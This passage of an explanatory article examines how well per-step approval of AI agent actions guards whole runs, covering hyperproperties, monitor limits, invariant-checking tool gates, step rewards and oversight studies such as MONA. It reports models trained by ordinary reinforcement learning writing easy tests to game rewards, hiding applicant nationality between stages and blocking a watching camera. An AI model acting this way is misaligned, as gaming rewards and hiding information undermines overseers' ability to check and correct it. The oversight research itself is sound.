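Suppose parents can return their concert tickets, and the school lets the agent refund anything from nothing to the full price. Each request starts a new run. Two families return their tickets on the same day because of illness, and one gets a full refund while the other gets nothing. Both decisions follow the school's instructions and are unfair only when compared with each other.

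Clarkson and Schneider, in *Hyperproperties* (2009), call requirements like this one hyperproperties. An ordinary property determines whether a single run is acceptable, while a hyperproperty determines whether a whole set of runs is. "The average response time in every run is under a second" is an ordinary property, because anyone can check it run by run. "The average over all runs is under a second" is a hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough. The rule against sending messages after reading a file involves several steps but only one run, so it is still an ordinary property. Finkbeiner's survey, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), lists robustness and the control of information among the requirements that nobody can judge from single runs.

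The indistinguishability argument applies here to the whole run. Suppose one school gives nothing to any family in this situation, and another gives a full refund to all but one. The run in which a family gets nothing is identical in both schools but unfair only in the second. A rater who sees only this run can't tell which school it comes from. The forecaster can't either, because the value of a state is the chance that this task succeeds, and the agent completed its task by deciding the request.

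The inspector may still find out if the school keeps earlier decisions in a database, because these belong to the world state and the inspector can look up similar cases. But sometimes the case needed for the comparison never occurred. If the agent must not take a family's name into account, for example, the inspector needs to know how it would have decided the same request under another name. No database contains that, so someone has to run the agent again with the name changed.

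Pandey and colleagues study a rule of this kind. An assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but its offers must not depend on why the user is busy. In an example close to theirs, the user is busy on Tuesday morning and free that afternoon. The assistant offers two o'clock if the morning appointment is an ordinary meeting and four o'clock if it is a confidential job interview. The user is free at both times, so each offer is fine by itself, but the difference between them reveals something about the appointment.

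Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violation of this rule. The rule is about pairs of runs, so no single run can break it, and flagging any single run would be a false alarm. A monitor that is allowed false alarms can catch violations, for instance by blocking every offer once the assistant has seen the reasons, but it would block nearly all of the assistant's work. The paper also shows that any run a monitor might see could have come from either an honest agent or a leaky one.

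Nine language models rated a pair of runs that together revealed an information leak. They almost always approved the actions when they saw them one by one, and flagged the pair when they saw both runs together. A search program had constructed the pair, so the test shows that what raters see affects their judgment, but it doesn't measure how often agents leak information this way.

A rater can't solve the problem by imagining the other run. Xu told models to imagine what the service would have answered if another customer's data had been different, and to compare that with the real answer. The models' balanced accuracy was 50.4%, about the same as guessing. It rose to 90.0% when they received a real second run and a rule for comparing the two.

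One extra run isn't enough if the agent's decisions vary by chance. A full refund in one run and none in the next might mean that the agent reacted to the name, or only that it is inconsistent. Telling these apart requires comparing how often each decision occurs under each name. Xu shows that the number of runs this takes grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a difference half as large needs four times as many runs.

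For some rules, whether a record reader can see a violation depends on how a company divides up the work. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of a hospital agent that brings forward several discharges. Each one is justified, but together they violate the observation period that the care guidelines require in aggregate. A record reader can see this if one run handles all the patients, but not if each patient gets a separate run and the reader reads the runs one at a time.

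### What each rater can tell

The table gives the results for all pairs. "Yes" means the rater can tell the run where the step is harmful from the run where it isn't.

| What goes wrong | Step-only rater | Record reader | Inspector | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small deviations break an overall limit | No | If the record contains them all | Yes | Yes |
| A step breaks a rule that depends on earlier steps | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
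| A step relies on an outdated fact | No | No | If nothing changes after the check | Knows the risk |
| An early choice fails because of a fact that nobody looked up | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An early choice fails because of a later event | No | No | No | Knows only the odds |
| The agent leaves out part of the task | No | At the end or at a deadline | At the end or at a deadline | Sees the chance of success fall |
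| Similar cases get different treatment | No | No | By comparing runs | By comparing runs |

Most of these failures are undetectable only when the rater sees too little. They include overspending, broken instructions, outdated facts, and early choices that one phone call would have shown to be wrong. Showing the rater more makes all of them detectable, but a "yes" in the table means only that the information is there, as Xu's results illustrate.

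All four raters miss two kinds of failure. One is a chance event after the step, which can ruin a run even when every approval was correct. The other is unequal treatment, which no one can detect by judging runs one at a time, however much they know about each run.

Omissions fall in between. The record reader and the inspector have no reason to reject any of the useful steps, but both can reject the final claim that the work is done. The forecaster can object earlier. If the agent is likely to forget the ramp, ordering it now gives the concert a better chance than proofreading the programme does, so the forecaster can reject the proofreading.

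### Does the forecaster exist?

No real rater knows the value of every state, so the last column is an upper limit on what step raters can detect. If even the forecaster can't distinguish two runs, a more skilful rater won't help, and a company that wants to prevent such failures has to do something other than rate steps.

The outcome of a step can be forecast exactly in small, closed problems. A simple program can work out the result of every position in noughts and crosses and reject any losing move. For open tasks, people can only approximate such a forecast by rerunning the agent from a copied state, and a few reruns rarely reveal small losses. Suppose each of 35 steps cuts the remaining chance of success by 2%. The chance falls from 100% to 49%, yet an evaluator who can detect only drops of ten points or more would approve every step. Even a rater who estimates the chance of success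 at each step can therefore let small losses add up, unless someone keeps a running total of the estimates.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest having software simulate how the run might continue before it allows a step. They leave open whether this can be made reliable without making the verdicts random. Schneider's limit on monitors wouldn't apply to such software, because he excluded monitors with information about future steps. He also left open how much that information would help. The quality of the forecast also depends on the simulator. A simulation of the bicycle shop's move would have produced a clash between card numbers and customer numbers only if its designer had thought of one.

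The forecaster's knowledge is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because the value of a state depends on which agent does the remaining work. Suppose compaction has removed the ramp from the agent's record. The hall and the orders haven't changed, but this agent is now less likely to succeed than a new one that starts with the school's full list. Two careful forecasters could therefore value the same world state differently because they expect different agents to finish the task.

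The objection is therefore right about real raters. At best, a real rater is a good inspector with some rough estimates. Besides the two classes already described, such a rater cannot detect failures from early choices whose merit depends on later events, such as the customer numbers in the bicycle shop, or from gradual losses too small to measure.

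## When is approving each step enough, and what must be added when it is not?

Approving each step can guarantee something about a whole run if the requirement translates into a test that a rater can apply to each step. This works if every approved step preserves a condition that held at the start, or if each step's score equals the change in the chance of success.

### A condition that every step preserves

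A museum asks an agent to organise the move of 300 paintings from an old store to a new one. The agent keeps separate lists for the old store, the van and the new store, and the museum requires every painting to be on exactly one list. At the start, all 300 are on the old store's list. The rater approves a step only if the requirement still holds afterwards. The rater would approve moving a painting from the old store's list to the van's, but not deleting it from the old store's list without adding it to another.

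This ensures that no painting drops off the lists. The requirement holds at the start and every approved step preserves it, so it still holds at the end of the run. Mathematicians call this argument induction and the requirement an invariant. The rater doesn't have to read earlier steps or predict later ones, and the run can be any length as long as the check is exact. The million-step Towers of Hanoi run similarly relied on software that could compare short answers exactly. A person who misses one violation in a hundred can't give the same guarantee.

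*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to software that controls a model's tool calls. The software keeps a store of trusted facts, such as the user's location or the results of an earlier search. Each tool has a precondition, which the trusted facts must meet before the software runs the tool, and a postcondition, which the response must meet before the software stores it. If a response fails its postcondition, the software discards it and tries another tool.

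Let S₀ be the trusted facts at the start and Sₖ the facts after k steps. The invariant must hold for S₀, and if it holds for Sₖ and the next call passes both checks, it must also hold for Sₖ₊₁. A rejected call leaves the facts unchanged. By induction, the invariant then holds for every state the run can reach. The paper only sketches this proof and assumes the hardest part, that no accepted response can break the invariant. Someone has to check that assumption for each tool.

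The proof shows that nothing bad gets into the store, but not that the agent completes the task. Under the paper's definition, a step is safe if the software accepts only responses that meet the tool's postcondition and stores them correctly. A step where the software accepts nothing is therefore safe, so a run in which every call fails and the agent gives up is safe throughout. The museum's agent could also drive one painting back and forth forever without breaking the rule about the lists.

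On MCP-Universe, a set of tasks that use live online services, ToolGate with GPT-5.2 completed 90% of the financial analysis tasks but only about 45% of the tasks on managing code repositories and about 36% of those on finding places and routes.

The checks did help, though. They rejected 29.4% of all tool calls, most often because the model had made up a value (8.4% of calls) or the tool had returned nothing (6.3%). Without the checks, the average success rate across the three kinds of task fell from 57.0% to 37.6%. These figures are somewhat uncertain because there were only 33 to 45 tasks of each kind, and because the paper's conclusion describes a different study, about when models should refuse to use a tool.

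The guarantee also covers only the store of facts, not a tool's effects on the world, because ToolGate runs a tool before it checks the response. In one example, a weather service leaves out the humidity, so ToolGate rejects the response and asks a second service. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but if a payment service's confirmation lacked a field, the money would already have been sent, and a second service would send it again. To protect real payments, software has to check the invariant before the action.

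### Choosing a strong enough condition

An invariant guarantees only the condition it specifies. In the workshop example, a rater who checked only that spending stayed within the budget would have approved the library. A stronger invariant would require that the money left always cover the cheapest way to buy everything still missing.

Booking the library breaks this condition because the money left doesn't cover its caterer's lunches, while booking the guild hall leaves enough. The stronger condition rules out the bad early choice because it accounts for the remaining work, but the rater needs to know what that work will cost.

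Requiring progress at every step can stop an agent from going in circles. If the museum requires every van trip to reduce the number of paintings outside the new store, the agent can make at most 300 trips. It can still stop early, so the rater must also reject "finished" while any painting is missing from the new store.

### Scores that add up to the outcome

For many tasks, nobody can write down a condition that separates good steps from bad ones. A rater could instead score each step by how much it changes the value of the state. In this invented four-step run, the task starts with a 50% chance of success and succeeds.

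| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 70% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Score of the step, in points | – | +20 | −30 | +40 | +20 |

The scores add up to 50 points, the final 100% minus the starting 50%, because each value in between is added in one score and subtracted in the next. A failed run from the same start adds up to −50 points whatever steps it takes, so at least one step must have a negative score, though that step isn't necessarily a mistake.

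An agent can't collect points by going in circles if the points for leaving a state and returning to it add up to zero. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes an earlier project in which a program learning to ride a bicycle earned points for moving towards a goal and lost none for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

Extra step rewards provably never change which behaviour is best if each reward equals a number assigned to the new state minus a number assigned to the old one. If later rewards count for less than immediate ones, the new state's number must be reduced accordingly before the subtraction. Any other kind of step reward changes the best behaviour in some environments.

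This guarantee holds even when estimates in the middle of a run are wrong, because their errors cancel out in the total. If someone had estimated the value after step 2 at 60% instead of 40%, the scores would have been +20, −10, +20 and +20, which still add up to 50. But a rater who approves each step has to decide before the total is known. A rater who rejects any step that lowers the estimate by more than 20 points would reject step 2 based on the true values and approve it based on the wrong ones. Approving steps therefore requires much more accurate estimates than adding up scores does.

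### The case for judging steps instead of outcomes

Judging only the result would be easier, but an agent trained on results may learn to score well in ways nobody wants. Checking only the result can also miss damage, as with the runs that destroyed data but still passed their tests.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue for building AI systems from steps that people can understand and judge directly. Such systems can help with tasks like long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where nobody can measure the outcome in time to learn from it. They also have less incentive to game an outcome measure if their training doesn't depend on one.

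Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a similar idea to develop a training method called *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and each step gets credit for rewards that come later. This teaches the agent to plan, but can also teach it tricks that take several steps.

Under MONA, a step gets credit only for its immediate reward and for the approval of an overseer, who judges how promising the step looks. The overseer must judge without knowing how the step turned out, because otherwise later rewards would influence the approval and the agent could still learn to hack the reward over several steps.

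They tested the method in three simple settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass.
- A language model reviewed loan applications in two stages, with rewards that depended on the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught it to pass this information between the stages in a hidden form.
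- An agent in a simple grid world had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes.

MONA prevented these tricks even though the overseer couldn't detect them. In the first setting, easy tests still make the second step easier, but the first step isn't rewarded for that, so training doesn't encourage the model to write easy tests.

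Agents trained with MONA earned less reward than ordinary agents. Part of this loss is intended, because the extra reward came from tricks. But the agent can't learn a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't recognise the value of its early steps. MONA also doesn't help when a step that the overseer sincerely approves turns out badly, as with the customer numbers in the bicycle shop. The settings were very small, and the two with language models had only two steps each.

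### What happens when agents train on both?

Most recent methods add step scores to outcomes instead of replacing them, and they get the scores in different ways:

- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second model on pairs of runs, one better than the other. It learns to score steps so that the sum of the scores predicts which run is better.
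- Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, have a judge model vote on each action after seeing the response to it. They add the average vote to the outcome.
- Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, ask an existing model whether each step made progress. They use the probability it gives for "yes" as the score.

| Method | Task | Outcomes alone | Outcomes and step scores |
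|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Online shopping | 77.4% | 86.5% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Puzzle about pushing boxes | 86.3% | 91.7% |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Competition maths with tools | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Using a graphical interface | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Fan, Zheng and colleagues | Household tasks in unfamiliar rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| Fan, Zheng and colleagues | Online shopping | 59.1% | 72.2% |

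Step scores improved every result. However, the gain on the graphical interface is small, and the agent's training tasks included the ones used to test it. The two shopping results aren't comparable because they come from different models.

Liu, Wang and colleagues claim improvements of 14% and 48% on simulated conversations, but the scores rose only from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 out of 10, which is about 2% and 7%.

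None of the three compares step scores alone with the combination, so they don't show how much the outcomes contribute. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a personal assistant on the judge's votes alone, to match the preferences of simulated users, but they didn't try adding outcomes. Results from Fan, Zheng and colleagues suggest why step scores help early in training. Their agent tried each task eight times, and in the first round all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks. When all eight fail, their outcomes are the same, but step scores can still identify which attempt came closest.

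How the two signals are combined also seems to matter. On the box puzzle, Liu, Wang and colleagues measured 85.9% success with outcomes alone, 87.5% when they added the puzzle's own step rewards, and 88.3% when they added their learned scores instead. Success was highest, at 93.0%, when they compared outcomes with other outcomes and step scores with other step scores before combining them. Each figure comes from a single run, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

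### When good scores teach the wrong behaviour

Fan, Zheng and colleagues also tried a simple rule in place of the model's judgement. The rule scored a household step 0 if it had no effect, repeated an earlier step or was invalid, and 1 otherwise. After 60 rounds of training with this rule, the agent completed 5.2% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, about the same as an untrained agent. Agents trained on outcomes alone completed 26.4%, and those trained with the model's scores completed 82.9%. Each result again comes from one run. Under the rule, the agent spent more of its steps looking around, checking what it was carrying and examining objects. A rater could reasonably approve any one of these steps, and they satisfy the rule, but they don't complete the task.

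The model's scores caused a similar problem in the shopping task, even though each score made sense. The untrained agent mostly bought the wrong products, so purchases got an average score of 0.08, while searches got 0.46. Training compared each step's score with the average for all steps, so it rewarded searching and discouraged buying. The agent learned to browse more and buy less, although it could succeed only by buying something.

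The researchers fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. The shopping results in the table above use this fix.

Scores equal to the change in value wouldn't have favoured browsing. If the agent has a 4% chance of success, buying the wrong product and browsing until the 15-step limit both reduce that chance to zero, so each scores −4 points in total.

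Fan, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their step scores don't have the form that Ng, Harada and Russell require, so the scores can change what the agent eventually learns. As in MONA, each step score applies only to its own step. But every step also gets credit for the final result, and the scoring model sees how the run ended, so MONA's protection against multi-step tricks doesn't apply.

### What do people stop when they approve actions one by one?

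Approving each action can work well when people can see the error. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a web agent that proposes one action at a time and lets the user reject an action, pause the agent or take over. In case studies on five websites, people and the agent together completed 95% of the tasks, with people carrying out only 15.2% of the steps.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making card payments, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. It worked well when the plan was good and users stepped in during execution when necessary, but users easily misjudged plans that seemed plausible. Checking each step against the plan won't reveal that the plan itself is wrong.

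People can also miss obvious problems when approval becomes routine, as most testers did in Anthropic's test with the dangerous command. The studies used different tasks and gave participants different amounts of control, so their results can't be combined into a single rate at which people catch errors.

### What can be added to step approval?

The table below lists four additions. The first two give the rater information that the better-informed raters in the earlier table already had, and the last two change what gets reviewed.

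| Addition | What it can catch | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints generated from the run so far | Overspending, broken instructions, misread responses | Facts that aren't in the record |
| A fresh look at the world state | Outdated facts, false confirmations | Changes after the check |
| Review at milestones | Poor designs, early choices with foreseeable problems | Later events that nobody could predict |
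| A check of the whole result against the original request | Omissions, forgotten constraints | Harm that the request doesn't mention |

**Constraints from the run's history.** *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) uses models to turn a run into a series of checks. Some constraints come from the tools' definitions and the company's policy. Others come from the task and the steps so far, so the software writes new ones as the run progresses. In one example, an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, and the software generates a constraint that counts the options in the tool's response and compares the count with the agent's claim. Code checks some constraints, and a model checks those that need judgement.

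The software records every violation with the evidence for it. A judge model then reads this log and the run, and names the first failure the agent didn't recover from. The researchers tested this on 170 failed runs in which people had marked the step where that failure occurred.

| Type of run | Runs | Judge alone | Judge with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
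| Cloud service incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The figures are the share of runs in which the judge named exactly the right step. The violations helped with customer service and the mixed tasks, but only by about five runs and four runs. The other two gains could be due to chance. Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75%, but that compares their system with an earlier method rather than with their own judge without the violations.

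Results also depend on when the software writes the constraints. On the mixed tasks, writing them step by step gave 61.5%, compared with 47.4% for writing them all at once from the finished run. Elsewhere the two approaches differed by less than two points. Writing them all at once raised the cost per run from 5 cents to 18 cents.

Some violations led the judge to misidentify the cause of a failure. In one run, the agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF, but it had not. Much later, a safety filter blocked an action. The judge named the block as the cause of the failure, although it was a consequence of the earlier mistake about the PDF.

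Missing information is harder to detect because it doesn't violate anything. A third of the customer service failures came from incomplete requests, and the judge never correctly identified this cause, with or without the violations.

This is only indirect evidence for using such constraints during a run. All 170 runs contained failures, so the tests don't show how often the constraints would interrupt a sound run or whether stopping at a violation would keep a run from failing.

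Checking the current state directly can catch errors that approving each step misses, because a confirmation already in the record may be false or out of date. For example, the agent that mistakenly treated a PDF as downloaded could have found the error by listing the files in the folder. Such a check is most useful just before an irreversible action, or before a step that relies on something other people can change.

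Checking only the form of a response isn't enough. ToolGate rejects empty responses, which would catch a job search that finds nothing because the service doesn't recognise a word. But an empty list is sometimes correct because no such jobs exist. Repeating the search with a word that should return results would help tell the two cases apart.

A milestone review looks at several steps together, so the reviewer can see a design that the individual steps don't reveal. It also limits how much work builds on a mistake. Suppose a 100-step run contains one mistake, equally likely to be at any step. If a reviewer looks only at the end, the agent takes about 50 more steps on average after the mistake. With a review every 25 steps, the average is about 12.

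Milestones work better just before choices become hard to change than at fixed intervals. In the code-search example, a reviewer could have questioned the design before the agent added a second language, when the agent would have had to rewrite only one checkpoint's worth of code.

The final check should compare the result with the user's original words, since a summary may have lost a constraint. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) tests such a check as part of a method for repairing runs. The agent writes a plan, carries it out and looks for the earliest step where the evidence contradicts the plan. It keeps everything before that step and redoes the rest. At the end, it checks the result against all the user's constraints.

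The quality of the final check greatly affects how many tasks an agent solves. With Claude Opus 4.6, an ordinary agent solved 61 of 120 shopping tasks. The repair method solved 67 when the model checked its own work, and 118 when the test's grading program reported which constraints the model had missed. These reports gave only facts, such as a hotel price outside the requested range, without explaining how to fix the problem.

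Zhang and colleagues point out that the result of 118 is an upper limit, because the agent got its feedback from the program that also graded it. Still, it suggests that the agent could fix most of its mistakes once it knew about them, but found few on its own. People who want a reliable final check should therefore turn the request into items that software can verify, such as a price limit or the number of guests, before the run begins.

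A final check is less useful when the agent never found the information it needed. On GAIA's research questions, the same model's success rate rose from 57.0% to 64.8% with its own checks and to 71.5% with feedback from the grading program. Zhang and colleagues explain that many of these runs contain no wrong step to fix, and that repeating the same searches returns the same results.

A final check also can't undo an email or restore a deleted backup, so someone still has to approve irreversible actions before they happen.
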